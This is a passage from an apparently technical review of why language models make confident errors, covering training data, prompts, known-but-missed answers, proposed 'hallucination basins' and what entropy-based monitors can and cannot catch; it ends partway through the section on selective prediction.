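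The exact increases in confident errors are uncertain because the paper's tables give different counts. For the tuned Qwen3 8B, one table lists 1,768 confident errors and another lists 924. Either count implies at least a tenfold increase over the base model.

In Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, confident errors increased at every stage of post-training. The base model made 63, and the count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO, and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions, so part of the change is a general increase in certainty. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also grew at each stage, from 4% to 8%, 12% and then 13%.

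The rise after supervised fine-tuning doesn't fit well with the two studies that found this stage fairly harmless. The choice of example answers may matter, and so may the measure, since token probability depends on wording as well as meaning. (The next section looks at how tuning sharpens the probabilities when the model also has the right answer available.)

Part of the increase in confident errors after tuning comes from the prompt. Chat models normally receive questions inside a template that marks the user's turn. Huang and colleagues removed this template and compared three tuned models with their base versions. Removing it eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The template therefore appears to account for most of the increase in two of the three models, although Huang and colleagues conclude that changes inside the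 model explain most of the overconfidence. Even without the template, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

Step-by-step reasoning, also called chain-of-thought reasoning, can make models either underconfident or overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned about maths problems before answering. The models' most common answer was almost always right, but many samples ended in different answers. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school maths problems in GSM8K, but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems.

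### Falsehoods and misleading patterns in training text

A model may repeat a false answer because the answer appeared in its training text. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the text, whether or not the text is true. If 95% of the passages on a question contain the same myth, a model that matches those frequencies will give the myth in about 95% of its samples. TruthfulQA tests for such misconceptions, and a later section covers how semantic entropy performs on it.

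Consistent falsehoods are harder to filter out than random ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced the wrong solution for every problem of the same type. Krestnikov then divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched the training frequencies would score 50%.

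A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of this probability when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they followed the consistent false rule, so in the second case it did not favour the correct solution. However, smaller models didn't favour correct solutions even over random errors, and in another experiment, the correct solution still received 55.6% when a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication.

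The false version of a fact has to dominate the true one in the training data to make a model confidently wrong, since an even split would make it hesitant. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the share of false texts. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 established facts, written as news, forum posts and other styles. Some texts replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

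| Share of texts with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

False answers replaced right ones, often abruptly during training. The share of unclear answers, which matched neither the true nor the false version, stayed roughly between 25% and 35%. It should have risen if repetition had merely confused the models.

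Churina and colleagues compared the model's scores for the first token of the right and wrong answers, though they didn't measure agreement across samples. When the model was trained only on false versions, the wrong answer's score at the last layer was higher by about 7.3 on average. A difference of that size makes the wrong token about 1,500 times as likely as the right one (e to the power 7.3). With 10% false texts, the right answer's score was still higher by 3 to 4 on average, which makes the right token roughly 20 to 55 times as likely as the wrong one.

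This is good evidence that repetition can make a model strongly prefer a falsehood. These texts covered little except the 52 facts, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a fact appears among billions of other sentences. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports a looser link in an exploratory analysis of existing models, which were more likely to classify a statement as not false when an elicited estimate of its frequency was higher.

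A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact that no training text misstates. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) added misleading correlations between certain family names and personal attributes to the training data. These led to consistent, high-confidence errors that uncertainty measures missed and that persisted after the researchers trained the models to refuse questions they couldn't answer. The paper also proves that a simplified type of learning system will inevitably rely on such correlations if it generalises well.

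Suppose that nearly everyone with a certain surname in the training text is Norwegian. When asked about the nationality of an unfamiliar person with that name, a model may say "Norwegian" in every sample, even if the person is Canadian. An unseen birthday is also a missing fact, but no pattern points to one date. This difference may explain why some gaps in knowledge lead to scattered guesses and others to confident errors.

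### Misleading text in the prompt

A false statement in the prompt can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (AAAI), using 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages accompanying the questions to be plausible but wrong. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the false one.

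The share of right answers per question clustered near zero with the false passages and was much more spread out without any passage. The researchers then looked at questions that a model answered correctly in over 60% of samples without a passage but in under 40% with the false one. A useful warning signal would have risen on these questions, but the uncertainty score stayed low or fell in all three models.

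When asked who the president of the United States is, Qwen2.5 7B favoured "Joe" as its first token, about 115 times as likely as the next candidate. After reading a passage stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it favoured the start of "Oliver" by a factor of more than 500,000.

The main results use a less direct measure. Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the size of the raw token scores and averaged it over the most certain tokens in each answer, which may be routine words rather than the false name or date. The study also doesn't report semantic entropy, and 15 wrong answers could in principle all differ, though most probably agree because the false passage usually points to one particular answer.

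Users who supply a document or connect a model to a search system often want answers based on that text, so following the passage isn't always a fault. The model's certainty then depends largely on how clearly the passage answers the question, and is weak evidence that the passage is true.

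## Can a model hold the right answer and still be certain of a wrong one?

The false passages in Zhou and colleagues' prompts gave the models a reason to change their answers. A model can also change from a right answer to a wrong one when the prompt contains nothing false. In an example from *HACK*, Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt began with an instruction to stick to the facts.

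*HACK* continues research that Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues began earlier the same year in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025). Both papers look for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer correctly.

### Knowledge and certainty

*HACK* classifies errors along two axes: whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, and whether it is certain of its wrong answer.

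| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The names can mislead, since an "uninformed guess" can be a falsehood that the model memorised in training and repeats every time. The earlier paper calls errors in the top-left cell CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". In one such error, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B first answered correctly that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. When the same question followed a schoolchild's request for help with a project, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of practically zero.

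An uncertainty monitor will miss an error the model is certain of, whether or not the model has the right answer, but the remedies may differ. A model that lacks the fact needs a source for it, such as a search system or further training. If the model already has the fact, changing the prompt or the model's activations might be enough.

### The three steps of the test

The researchers first tested what each model knew. They put questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three worked examples in the prompt. For each question, they took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. A question counted as known if all six answers exactly matched the reference, and as unknown if none did. About two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions were known and 30% unknown. On Natural Questions, about a third were known and more than 60% unknown. They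 set aside the remaining questions, which were less than 6% of each set.

In the second step, the researchers repeated the known questions with an opening text before each one. Some openings were instructions to be accurate, some imitated a persona such as a nervous speaker, and some were ordinary requests for help. One opening described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only half marks to pass a test, and included deliberate spelling mistakes. The models gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7–14% of the known Natural Questions. The instructions to be accurate caused nearly as many errors as the personas did.

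The wording may not have caused all of these errors, because the new prompts contained only one worked example instead of three. In a separate check of the knowledge test, removing all the examples reduced its agreement with the other versions to about 80%. The models may therefore answer some "known" questions correctly only when given enough examples.

The last step measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off t that minimised

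(wrong answers more certain than t) + (right answers less certain than t)

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose there are 100 of each. A strict cut-off leaves 20 wrong answers above it and 30 right answers below it, a total of 50 misplaced answers. A looser one leaves 35 wrong answers above and 10 right answers below, a total of 45. The rule picks the looser cut-off, so 35% of the errors count as certain instead of 20%. The result therefore depends on how certain the model is of its right answers, too.

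An answer can also count as "certain" at a fairly low probability. In one setting, Simhi and colleagues' cut-off for the base version of Mistral 7B was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors were above it. Huang and colleagues, by comparison, required an average token probability of 0.95. In the chat version of Mistral, however, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more.

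### A share of which errors?

In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, question set and measure. For Mistral 7B, the share changed noticeably with the measure used.

| Measure of certainty | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Chat, TriviaQA | Chat, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
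| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

On Natural Questions, the chat version has a lower share by the two probability measures and a higher share by semantic entropy. Each model has its own cut-off, so we can't tell from these numbers whether chat training made Mistral more certain of its errors.

These percentages leave out the questions that the models couldn't answer, so none of them is a share of all errors. Base Mistral knew the answers to 7,108 of the Natural Questions and never answered another 14,689 correctly. After the ordinary requests for help, it got 9.2% of the known questions wrong, or about 650. If it also got all the unknown questions wrong, the known ones accounted for about 4% of its errors. Errors made with certainty on known questions would then be only 1–2% of all errors, and a similar calculation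 for TriviaQA gives the same range. These estimates are rough because the certainty tests used a larger set of questions and stricter filters.

Confident errors could make up a much larger share of all errors, because *HACK* doesn't report how certain the models were on questions they didn't know the answer to. The researchers also provoked the errors they studied, and errors in ordinary use may have different causes.

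Some of the certain errors may not be errors. Simhi and colleagues removed 10–45% of the candidates to exclude right answers in a different form, but two of their six published examples are still doubtful. One is a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the model answered "species richness", which is the more precise term. The other is a question about who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model answered Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018 remake.

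The researchers tested whether high-certainty errors were noise by comparing the errors that two prompts produced. They measured overlap as the number of high-certainty errors common to both prompts divided by the number that appeared with either. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, with first-token probability as the measure of certainty, the overlap was 35%, compared with 13% for random groups of errors of the same size. This is good evidence that high-certainty errors aren't random. But the least certain errors overlapped by 29%, so most of this consistency isn't specific to high-certainty errors.

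### Did the model really know the answer?

A model that gives the right answer six times with one prompt may still lose access to the fact when the prompt changes. *HACK* tests this by steering, the method Kumaran and colleagues used to change Gemma's confidence. It takes the average difference between the model's activations on right and wrong answers, multiplies it by five, and adds the result in 48 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens). Steering adds no outside facts, so it should correct more errors when the model already has the answer than when it doesn't.

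On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones. On Natural Questions, it corrected 7–23% and 2–7%. At least 93% of right answers stayed right. The higher correction rate on known questions supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors on known questions remained. It might also have a simpler explanation, because a change of prompt had been enough to turn the answers to known questions from right to wrong, and almost any disturbance might turn some of them back. A control that added a random vector of the same size would help to rule this out.

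A more recent test counts far more errors as recoverable, but uses a weaker standard of knowledge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model gave a wrong answer, they tried about ten rewordings of the question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. They classed the error as a "semantic illusion" if any attempt produced the right answer, which happened for 62% of the wrong answers.

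A model can get a single rewording right by guessing. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, ten rewordings will produce at least one right answer 40% of the time. When given 30 rewordings of a recoverable question, the models typically answered only 13–17% of them correctly, whereas *HACK* required six right answers out of six. Still, the recoverable errors were much easier to fix. Of the errors they detected, seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable ones and 4% of those that no rewording had fixed.

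Kim and colleagues call the remaining errors "confabulations", a word Farquhar and colleagues used for nearly the opposite, errors that change at random from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues also count an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt, so their 62% is not based on a measurement of certainty. When they added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%. Most of the answers that left this group moved to a separate category for questions on which the model expressed doubt at least once.

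Newer commercial models also fail to use facts they have. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

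Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are common in the training text, such as the one between short distances and walking. In another test, models chose which of two similar scientists matched a description. For many of the wrong choices, the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The study didn't measure certainty, so it doesn't show how certain the models were of their wrong answers.

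### Correcting or withholding the certain errors

*HACK* also tests how well existing methods handle errors that a model makes with certainty despite knowing the right answer. Its measure, the CM-Score, is the share of these errors that a method prevents, for example by declining to answer. Prompts that asked the model to check itself did worst, followed by methods that withhold uncertain answers. Correctness probes did better. The best results came from a probe trained on data adjusted so that 65% of the examples were errors made with certainty, but it beat existing methods by only 1–5%.

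As in Tan and colleagues' tests, the uncertainty methods scored poorly partly because the researchers had selected errors with low uncertainty. An ordinary probe did almost as well on errors the model was certain of as on errors in general.

### Probability on the right answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, look for the right answer in the model's probabilities at the moment it gives a wrong one. Their models usually begin a short answer immediately, so the first token matters most. For each question, the researchers collect the first tokens of every accepted form of the right answer, including variants with different capitals. If S is this set of tokens, the probability mass on the right answer is

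P_mass = Σ P(v | question)

where the sum runs over the tokens v in S.

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" (the start of another accepted name) 0.131. Rarer forms bring the total to 0.501. Greedy decoding picks the most likely single token, which is "Mos" (the start of "Moscow") at 0.312, even though the right answer's first tokens have more probability in total.

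Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if this mass is at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow users' requests) on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the table shows six of them. The three percentage columns give shares of all of a model's errors, and the last column covers only errors with a wrong first token.

| Model | Commitment failures | Wrong first token | Right first token, wrong answer | Average probability of the wrong first token |
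|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16.5% | 2.9% | 13.5% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 31.5% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.7% | 6.0% | 34.7% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.7% | 3.3% | 12.4% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 8.8% | 23.7% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0% | 10.2% | 36.8% | 0.49 |

The share of errors that are commitment failures rises with model size, from 16% in the smallest Llama model to 47% in the largest, and the trend is the same with a cut-off of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4. The number of commitment failures also rises, from 401 to 780, while other errors fall from 2,158 to 879.

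### What instruction tuning changes

In base models, the average probability of the wrong first token stayed near 0.3 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes large models put more probability on one token, whether it is right or wrong. This fits the evidence in the previous section that tuned models are more often overconfident than base models. The comparison is cleanest for Llama, because most of the smaller Qwen base models began with blank lines instead of an answer and got no more than 3% of the questions right.

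Tuning doesn't explain why commitment failures become more common as models get larger. The base versions of the two largest models had rates of 40% and 42%, close to those of the tuned versions. Tuning did change how the probability was distributed. With a cut-off of 0.1, the base versions had more commitment failures than the tuned ones, and with 0.4 they had fewer.

The Saint Basil's example is not typical of large tuned models. When the tuned Qwen2.5 72B got the first token wrong, more than 99% of the right answer's probability was usually on a single token, so there was little to gain from adding up the answer's different forms. The wrong token was typically 1.65 times as likely as all the right ones combined. When Yeom and colleagues grouped equivalent tokens before choosing, they corrected about 6% of these errors in the two largest base models, but only about 2% in the tuned versions.

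The paper mainly explains the difference by how the model distributes probability among forms of the right answer, concentrating it on one form when it answers correctly and spreading it over several when it makes an error. The paper's appendix suggests a different cause for larger tuned models. In Qwen3.5 9B, the total probability on the right answer averaged about 0.26 for errors with a wrong first token and 0.79 for correct answers. In these errors, the model mainly gave the right answer less total probability, rather than spreading the same amount over more forms.

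### How much does the first token show?

In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token was right but its answer was wrong. For example, the model might answer "Adam Levine" when the right answer is "Adam Smith". If it gives "Adam" a probability of 0.9, all of that counts as mass on the right answer. But if it then gives "Levine" 0.95 and "Smith" 0.01, the probability of "Adam Smith" is only 0.009, and the first-token mass is high only because both names begin with "Adam".

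Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They prove that the mass approximates the model's belief in the right answer only if other answers rarely begin with the same tokens. In these cases, they checked whether the second token also matched an accepted answer. It did in 77% of them for the largest tuned Qwen model and 83% for the largest Llama model. When it matched, the model had almost no uncertainty about that token.

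That could mean that the models commit early to a whole wrong phrase, as the paper argues, or that some answers were marked incorrectly. One of the paper's examples is "George Washington Carver" when the right answer is George Washington. The researchers marked answers by substring matching, which normally accepts any response that contains the reference answer, so it should have accepted this one. Llama 3.1 8B also got only 33% of the questions right. In *HACK*, which used different questions and prompts, the base version of the same model was right all six times on 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31% of Natural Questions. If strict marking rejected some right answers, those answers would look like the cases in which the first two tokens match and the model is nearly certain.

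The errors with a wrong first token are better evidence that the model had some access to the right answer. They make up 3–10% of all errors, far less than the headline range of 16–47%. Even the 3–10% figure may be too high, since "Saint" could begin Saint Petersburg as well as Saint Basil's.

These errors also rarely look confident when the model is sampled repeatedly. If the right answer's first tokens have a probability of at least 0.2, the wrong token has at most 0.8, so ten samples at temperature 1 will all begin with the wrong token at most 11% of the time. An uncertainty monitor therefore has a good chance of flagging the question.

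The most certain commitment failures are therefore likely to be those with a right first token, where the probability mass is the weakest evidence of what the model knows. *HACK* avoids this problem by taking its evidence of knowledge from a different prompt. A model can give the right answer in all six tests and still assign it almost no probability when the wording changes, as Llama did with the hydrochloric acid question.

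## Do confident errors form a basin inside the model?

When a model keeps returning to one false answer, researchers sometimes say it has fallen into a basin. The word can describe just the model's outputs, but two papers from 2026 apply it to the model's internal states. They propose that wrong answers correspond to regions of activations that are easy to enter and hard to leave.

### What a basin is

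The term "basin" comes from the study of dynamical systems, which apply a rule to a state over and over. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* give the example f(x) = x²(3 − 2x). If you start at 0.4, the rule gives 0.35, then 0.28, then 0.20, and the values approach 0. If you start at 0.6, it gives 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, and the values approach 1. Every starting value between 0 and 0.5 leads to 0, and every starting value between 0.5 and 1 leads to 1.

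Here 0 and 1 are attractors. States that start close to an attractor stay close and eventually get as near to it as you like. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up there. To test for a basin, you displace a state, let the rule run, and see where the state goes. If you move 0.4 to 0.45, it still ends at 0, but if you move it to 0.55, it ends at 1. The word "attractor" only describes where the values go and doesn't mean that anything at 0 pulls them in.

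A language model has a basin in the loose sense if many random draws lead to the same wrong answer. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted meet this definition, and researchers can find them from the model's answers alone. A model has a basin in the literal sense if activations close to those that produce a wrong answer move back towards them as the computation continues, and lead to the same answer.

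An ordinary language model fits the mathematical definition of a basin poorly because it doesn't apply a single rule indefinitely. A model with 28 layers applies 28 different rules once each, and its input grows with every token. Researchers can still test whether a displaced state returns within the remaining layers or tokens, which is a weaker property.

Looped models, which apply the same update to their internal state many times, allow a proper test. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, trained a small looped model to solve eight equations with eight unknowns, each of which could be 0, 1 or 2. They kept the problem fixed, varied the starting state, and recorded where each run ended. Early in training, runs settled at various stable points, most of them wrong answers. About 150,000 steps into training, these points became unstable, and runs began to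 reach the right answer, often after staying near a wrong one for a while. Wrong answers can therefore have literal basins in a neural network, but this model is very different from a chatbot.

### Distance from the average error

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, define a basin at each layer as a ball. Its centre μ is the average activation for uninformative inputs such as "The" or "Hello", and it contains every state h with

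‖h − μ‖ ≤ r

for a chosen radius r. They add two requirements: states that enter the ball must stay in it at later layers, and all states in the ball must produce the same output probabilities, whatever the input was.

Most confident errors do not meet the requirement of identical outputs, because the model's output depends on the question. A model that always names aluminium as the lightest structural metal, for example, gives different answers to other questions.

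Cherukuri and Varshney prove that states stay trapped if every layer shrinks their distance from the centre. In their proof, each layer multiplies this distance by at most L(1 + A + F), where L, A and F are upper bounds on how much the layer's normalisation, attention and feed-forward parts can stretch distances. They assume that L is below 1, but the whole product has to be below 1 for the proof to work. With L = 0.9 and A = F = 0.2, the product is 1.26, so the proof doesn't guarantee trapping. Experiments are needed to find out whether real layers trap states.

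The experiments use a different centre, the average state for wrong answers. Each state's score compares its distance from this centre with its distance from the average state for right answers. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for six models. MuSiQue has questions that require several facts, HaluEval has questions and summaries, and FEVER has claims to verify.

| Model | MuSiQue | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | FEVER | TruthfulQA |
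|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.57 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.70 | – | – | 0.94 |

The perfect scores on MuSiQue are suspicious because they appear at layer 1 or 3, before the model has done much processing. Cherukuri and Varshney say they took the states from the models' own generation, but their prompt templates for MuSiQue and the HaluEval questions already contain an answer, and the right and wrong labels come from the datasets. The scores may therefore partly reflect differences in wording between the supplied right and wrong answers. Even a real separation wouldn't show attraction, because two groups of states can lie in different places without attracting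 nearby states.

Cherukuri and Varshney report that on TruthfulQA, the separation between the states for right and wrong answers is close to chance for every model. They attribute this overlap to models recalling misconceptions as confidently as facts. But their table gives AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.94 on this set and lists a basin for five of the six models, so the negative result is doubtful. They also acknowledge that their theory fails when a model has confident false memories, which is a more serious limit for explaining confident errors.

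They then tested causation by moving right-answer states towards the wrong-answer centre:

h_α = (1 − α)h + αμ

At α = 0 the state is unchanged, and at α = 1 it is at the wrong-answer centre. The estimated probability of a hallucination rose as α increased, which the paper presents as direct evidence of an attractor. But that estimate comes from a logistic classifier trained to separate right-answer states from wrong-answer ones. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, which changes linearly with α. If the classifier gives the wrong-answer centre a higher probability of hallucination than the starting state, the probability has to rise at every step, whether or not the model would produce a false answer.

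In another version, they shifted the activations while the model generated text, but they used only five prompts and the same classifier. A test of attraction would move a state part of the way and check whether the remaining layers carried it further. The closest they come to this is reporting how often states leave the ball after entering it, for one model on one question set.

### Swapping activations between runs

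Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, comes closer to testing for attraction by changing activations and then letting the model continue. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5 1.5B, a 28-layer model, 61 prompts and sampled 20 completions of each at temperature 0.7. On 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with Naypyidaw three times, and wrongly 17 times with answers such as Yangon.

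The main experiment used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Akarlar patched one layer at a time, just after the first generated token, and then let the model continue. Patching from a wrong run into a right one tests whether the change corrupts the answer, and patching in the other direction tests whether the change corrects it. Eight prompts with three trials each gave 24 trials per layer and direction.

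Corruption worked best at layer 20, where 87.5% of right runs became wrong. Correction worked best at layer 24, where 33.3% of wrong runs became right. When the model answered the prompts again without a swap, it was right 10.4% of the time. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

These two rates are the highest of 28 layers, so they are likely too high. Akarlar also repeated the layer 20 swap in two other tests, where corruption was much less common.

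| Test of the swap at layer 20 | Right runs corrupted | Wrong runs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 87.5% | 20.8% |
| Comparison of steps | 58–67% | 29.2% |
| Comparison of swaps lasting one to four steps (one-step result) | 58.3% | 12.5% |

The results for all 28 layers raise a bigger problem. The averages below also include completions that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

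| Final answer (calculated) | Right run with a wrong run's activation | Wrong run with a right run's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 15% | 16% |
| Wrong | 68% | 67% |
| Neither | 17% | 17% |

The two columns are almost identical. On average, the final answer did not depend on whether the run had started right or wrong, or on the direction of the swap. You would expect this if the model had in effect restarted the prompt each time. The model usually gets these prompts wrong, so most right runs would become wrong and few wrong runs would become right, even if there were no attractor.

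The 10.4% baseline doesn't rule this out. It comes from 48 samples, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 22%. Akarlar also ran controls only for correction. We can't tell how much of the corruption came from the wrong run's activation without knowing how often right runs turn wrong without a swap, or after a swap from an unrelated prompt.

The best correction result is also weak evidence. If the true rate were 16% at every layer and the layers were independent, at least one of the 28 layers would reach 33% by chance more than half the time. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory and calls for a follow-up with at least 100 trials per condition.

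### Does the evidence require attractors?

There is a simpler explanation than a basin for why the model doesn't return to Naypyidaw. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so once the model has written "Yangon", the rest of the sentence will usually be about Yangon.

This also explains Akarlar's finding that right and wrong runs diverge abruptly. Their probabilities were identical for the first token, and on 23 of 25 prompts they differed sharply for the second. Two runs with the same prompt must have the same probabilities for the first token, but after that they are usually continuing different text.

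Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described this effect in GPT-4 and an early version of ChatGPT in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked yes-or-no questions that take several steps to solve, and the models answered in the first token over 95% of the time. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it recognised that 13 is not a factor. Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of the false claims in its own explanations when given them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

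Both models made far fewer errors when the prompt asked them to think step by step before answering. Their error rate fell to zero on questions about US senators and to 10% or less on those about prime numbers. An early answer can therefore lead a model to make false claims that it would otherwise reject.

Much depends on the first token of a short answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model finish corrected 40–50% of the errors in 13 models and a smaller share in the three weakest. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so the improvement didn't come simply from starting the answer for the model.

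The right first token also gives away part of the answer, so these results don't show that the models knew all the answers they completed. Supplying that token corrected about two-thirds of the errors when it had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third when it ranked below the top thousand.

Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern in 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5 9B. Uncertainty peaked where the answer itself began, and the probability of the right answer's first tokens was close to zero everywhere else. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, and the basin theory could explain this by saying that the first token moves the model into one basin or another. That explanation adds little unless the theory also predicts how the model responds when an activation is displaced but the text stays the same.

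Displaced activations sometimes recover. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), researchers moved a model's internal state away from its usual path at different layers. States displaced in the middle layers tended to return towards the path, while other displacements often led far from it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the effect of an injected activation fades over the following layers. Neither result is specific to wrong answers, and right answers may resist disturbance just as well, so a model's resistance to a correction isn't enough to show a hallucination basin.

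The simpler explanation doesn't account for why a model produces the same wrong first token in every sample. The token only needs a probability close to 1 for this to happen, and repeated falsehoods in training or a misleading prompt can raise it that high.

### Are these errors in the low-entropy group?

Neither paper measures semantic entropy. Their basins are regions of activations, while the low-entropy group is a set of questions, including some the model consistently answers correctly. To connect the two, researchers would have to sample each question repeatedly and check whether the consistent errors came from states inside a basin.

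Akarlar did sample repeatedly, but the swap experiment used only prompts with both right and wrong completions, so none of them led to a self-consistent error. The lowest possible semantic entropy for such a prompt is 0.33, when 18 of the 20 completions give the same wrong answer and two are right. Completions for the other 26 prompts in the group of 27 were more divided. An uncertainty monitor has a reasonable chance of flagging most of these questions.

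Nine prompts led to wrong completions in all 20 samples, so they had no correct run to copy from. These were the prompts most likely to produce confident errors. One falsely stated that Shakespeare wrote *Don Quixote*, and the other eight were about invented things such as the "Treaty of Borgovia". Even these prompts may not have had low entropy, since the model could have invented different details about the treaty each time.

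Akarlar also tried to use the model's activations before it generated any text to predict how often it would be wrong. The predictions correlated at 0.78 with the actual error rates. But they didn't correlate significantly within the prompts about invented things or within those containing a false premise, so they mainly reflected the type of prompt. The result doesn't show that a prompt had already placed the model in a basin leading to one particular answer.

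A direct test would compare questions on which every sample gives the same wrong answer to questions on which every sample gives the same right answer with a similar probability. Researchers would shift the activations by equal amounts, leave the text unchanged, and measure how often the original answer returned. If right and wrong answers returned equally often, the basin would be a feature of confident answers in general, and detecting it wouldn't help a monitor find the wrong ones.

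## What can a monitor based on uncertainty catch, and what does it miss?

Because semantic entropy is zero for every unanimous answer, right or wrong, a monitor that uses only this score must release all such answers or withhold them all. This limitation matters more when more of the unanimous answers are wrong or when the developer needs a lower error rate.

### How selective prediction works

A selective prediction system answers a question only if its risk score, such as semantic entropy, is no higher than a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

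Operators usually set an error budget, the highest error rate they will tolerate, and look for the highest coverage within it, according to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026). In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) do this by grading the model's answers to held-out questions reserved for this purpose. They then choose the largest threshold that keeps selective risk within the budget.

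Suppose a developer has marked a model's answers to 200 held-out questions and drawn ten samples for each.

| Highest entropy allowed | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all ten samples agree) | 100 | 8 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.33 (a 9–1 split) | 130 | 14 | 65% | 11% |
| 0.50 (an 8–2 split) | 150 | 21 | 75% | 14% |
| No limit | 200 | 50 | 100% | 25% |

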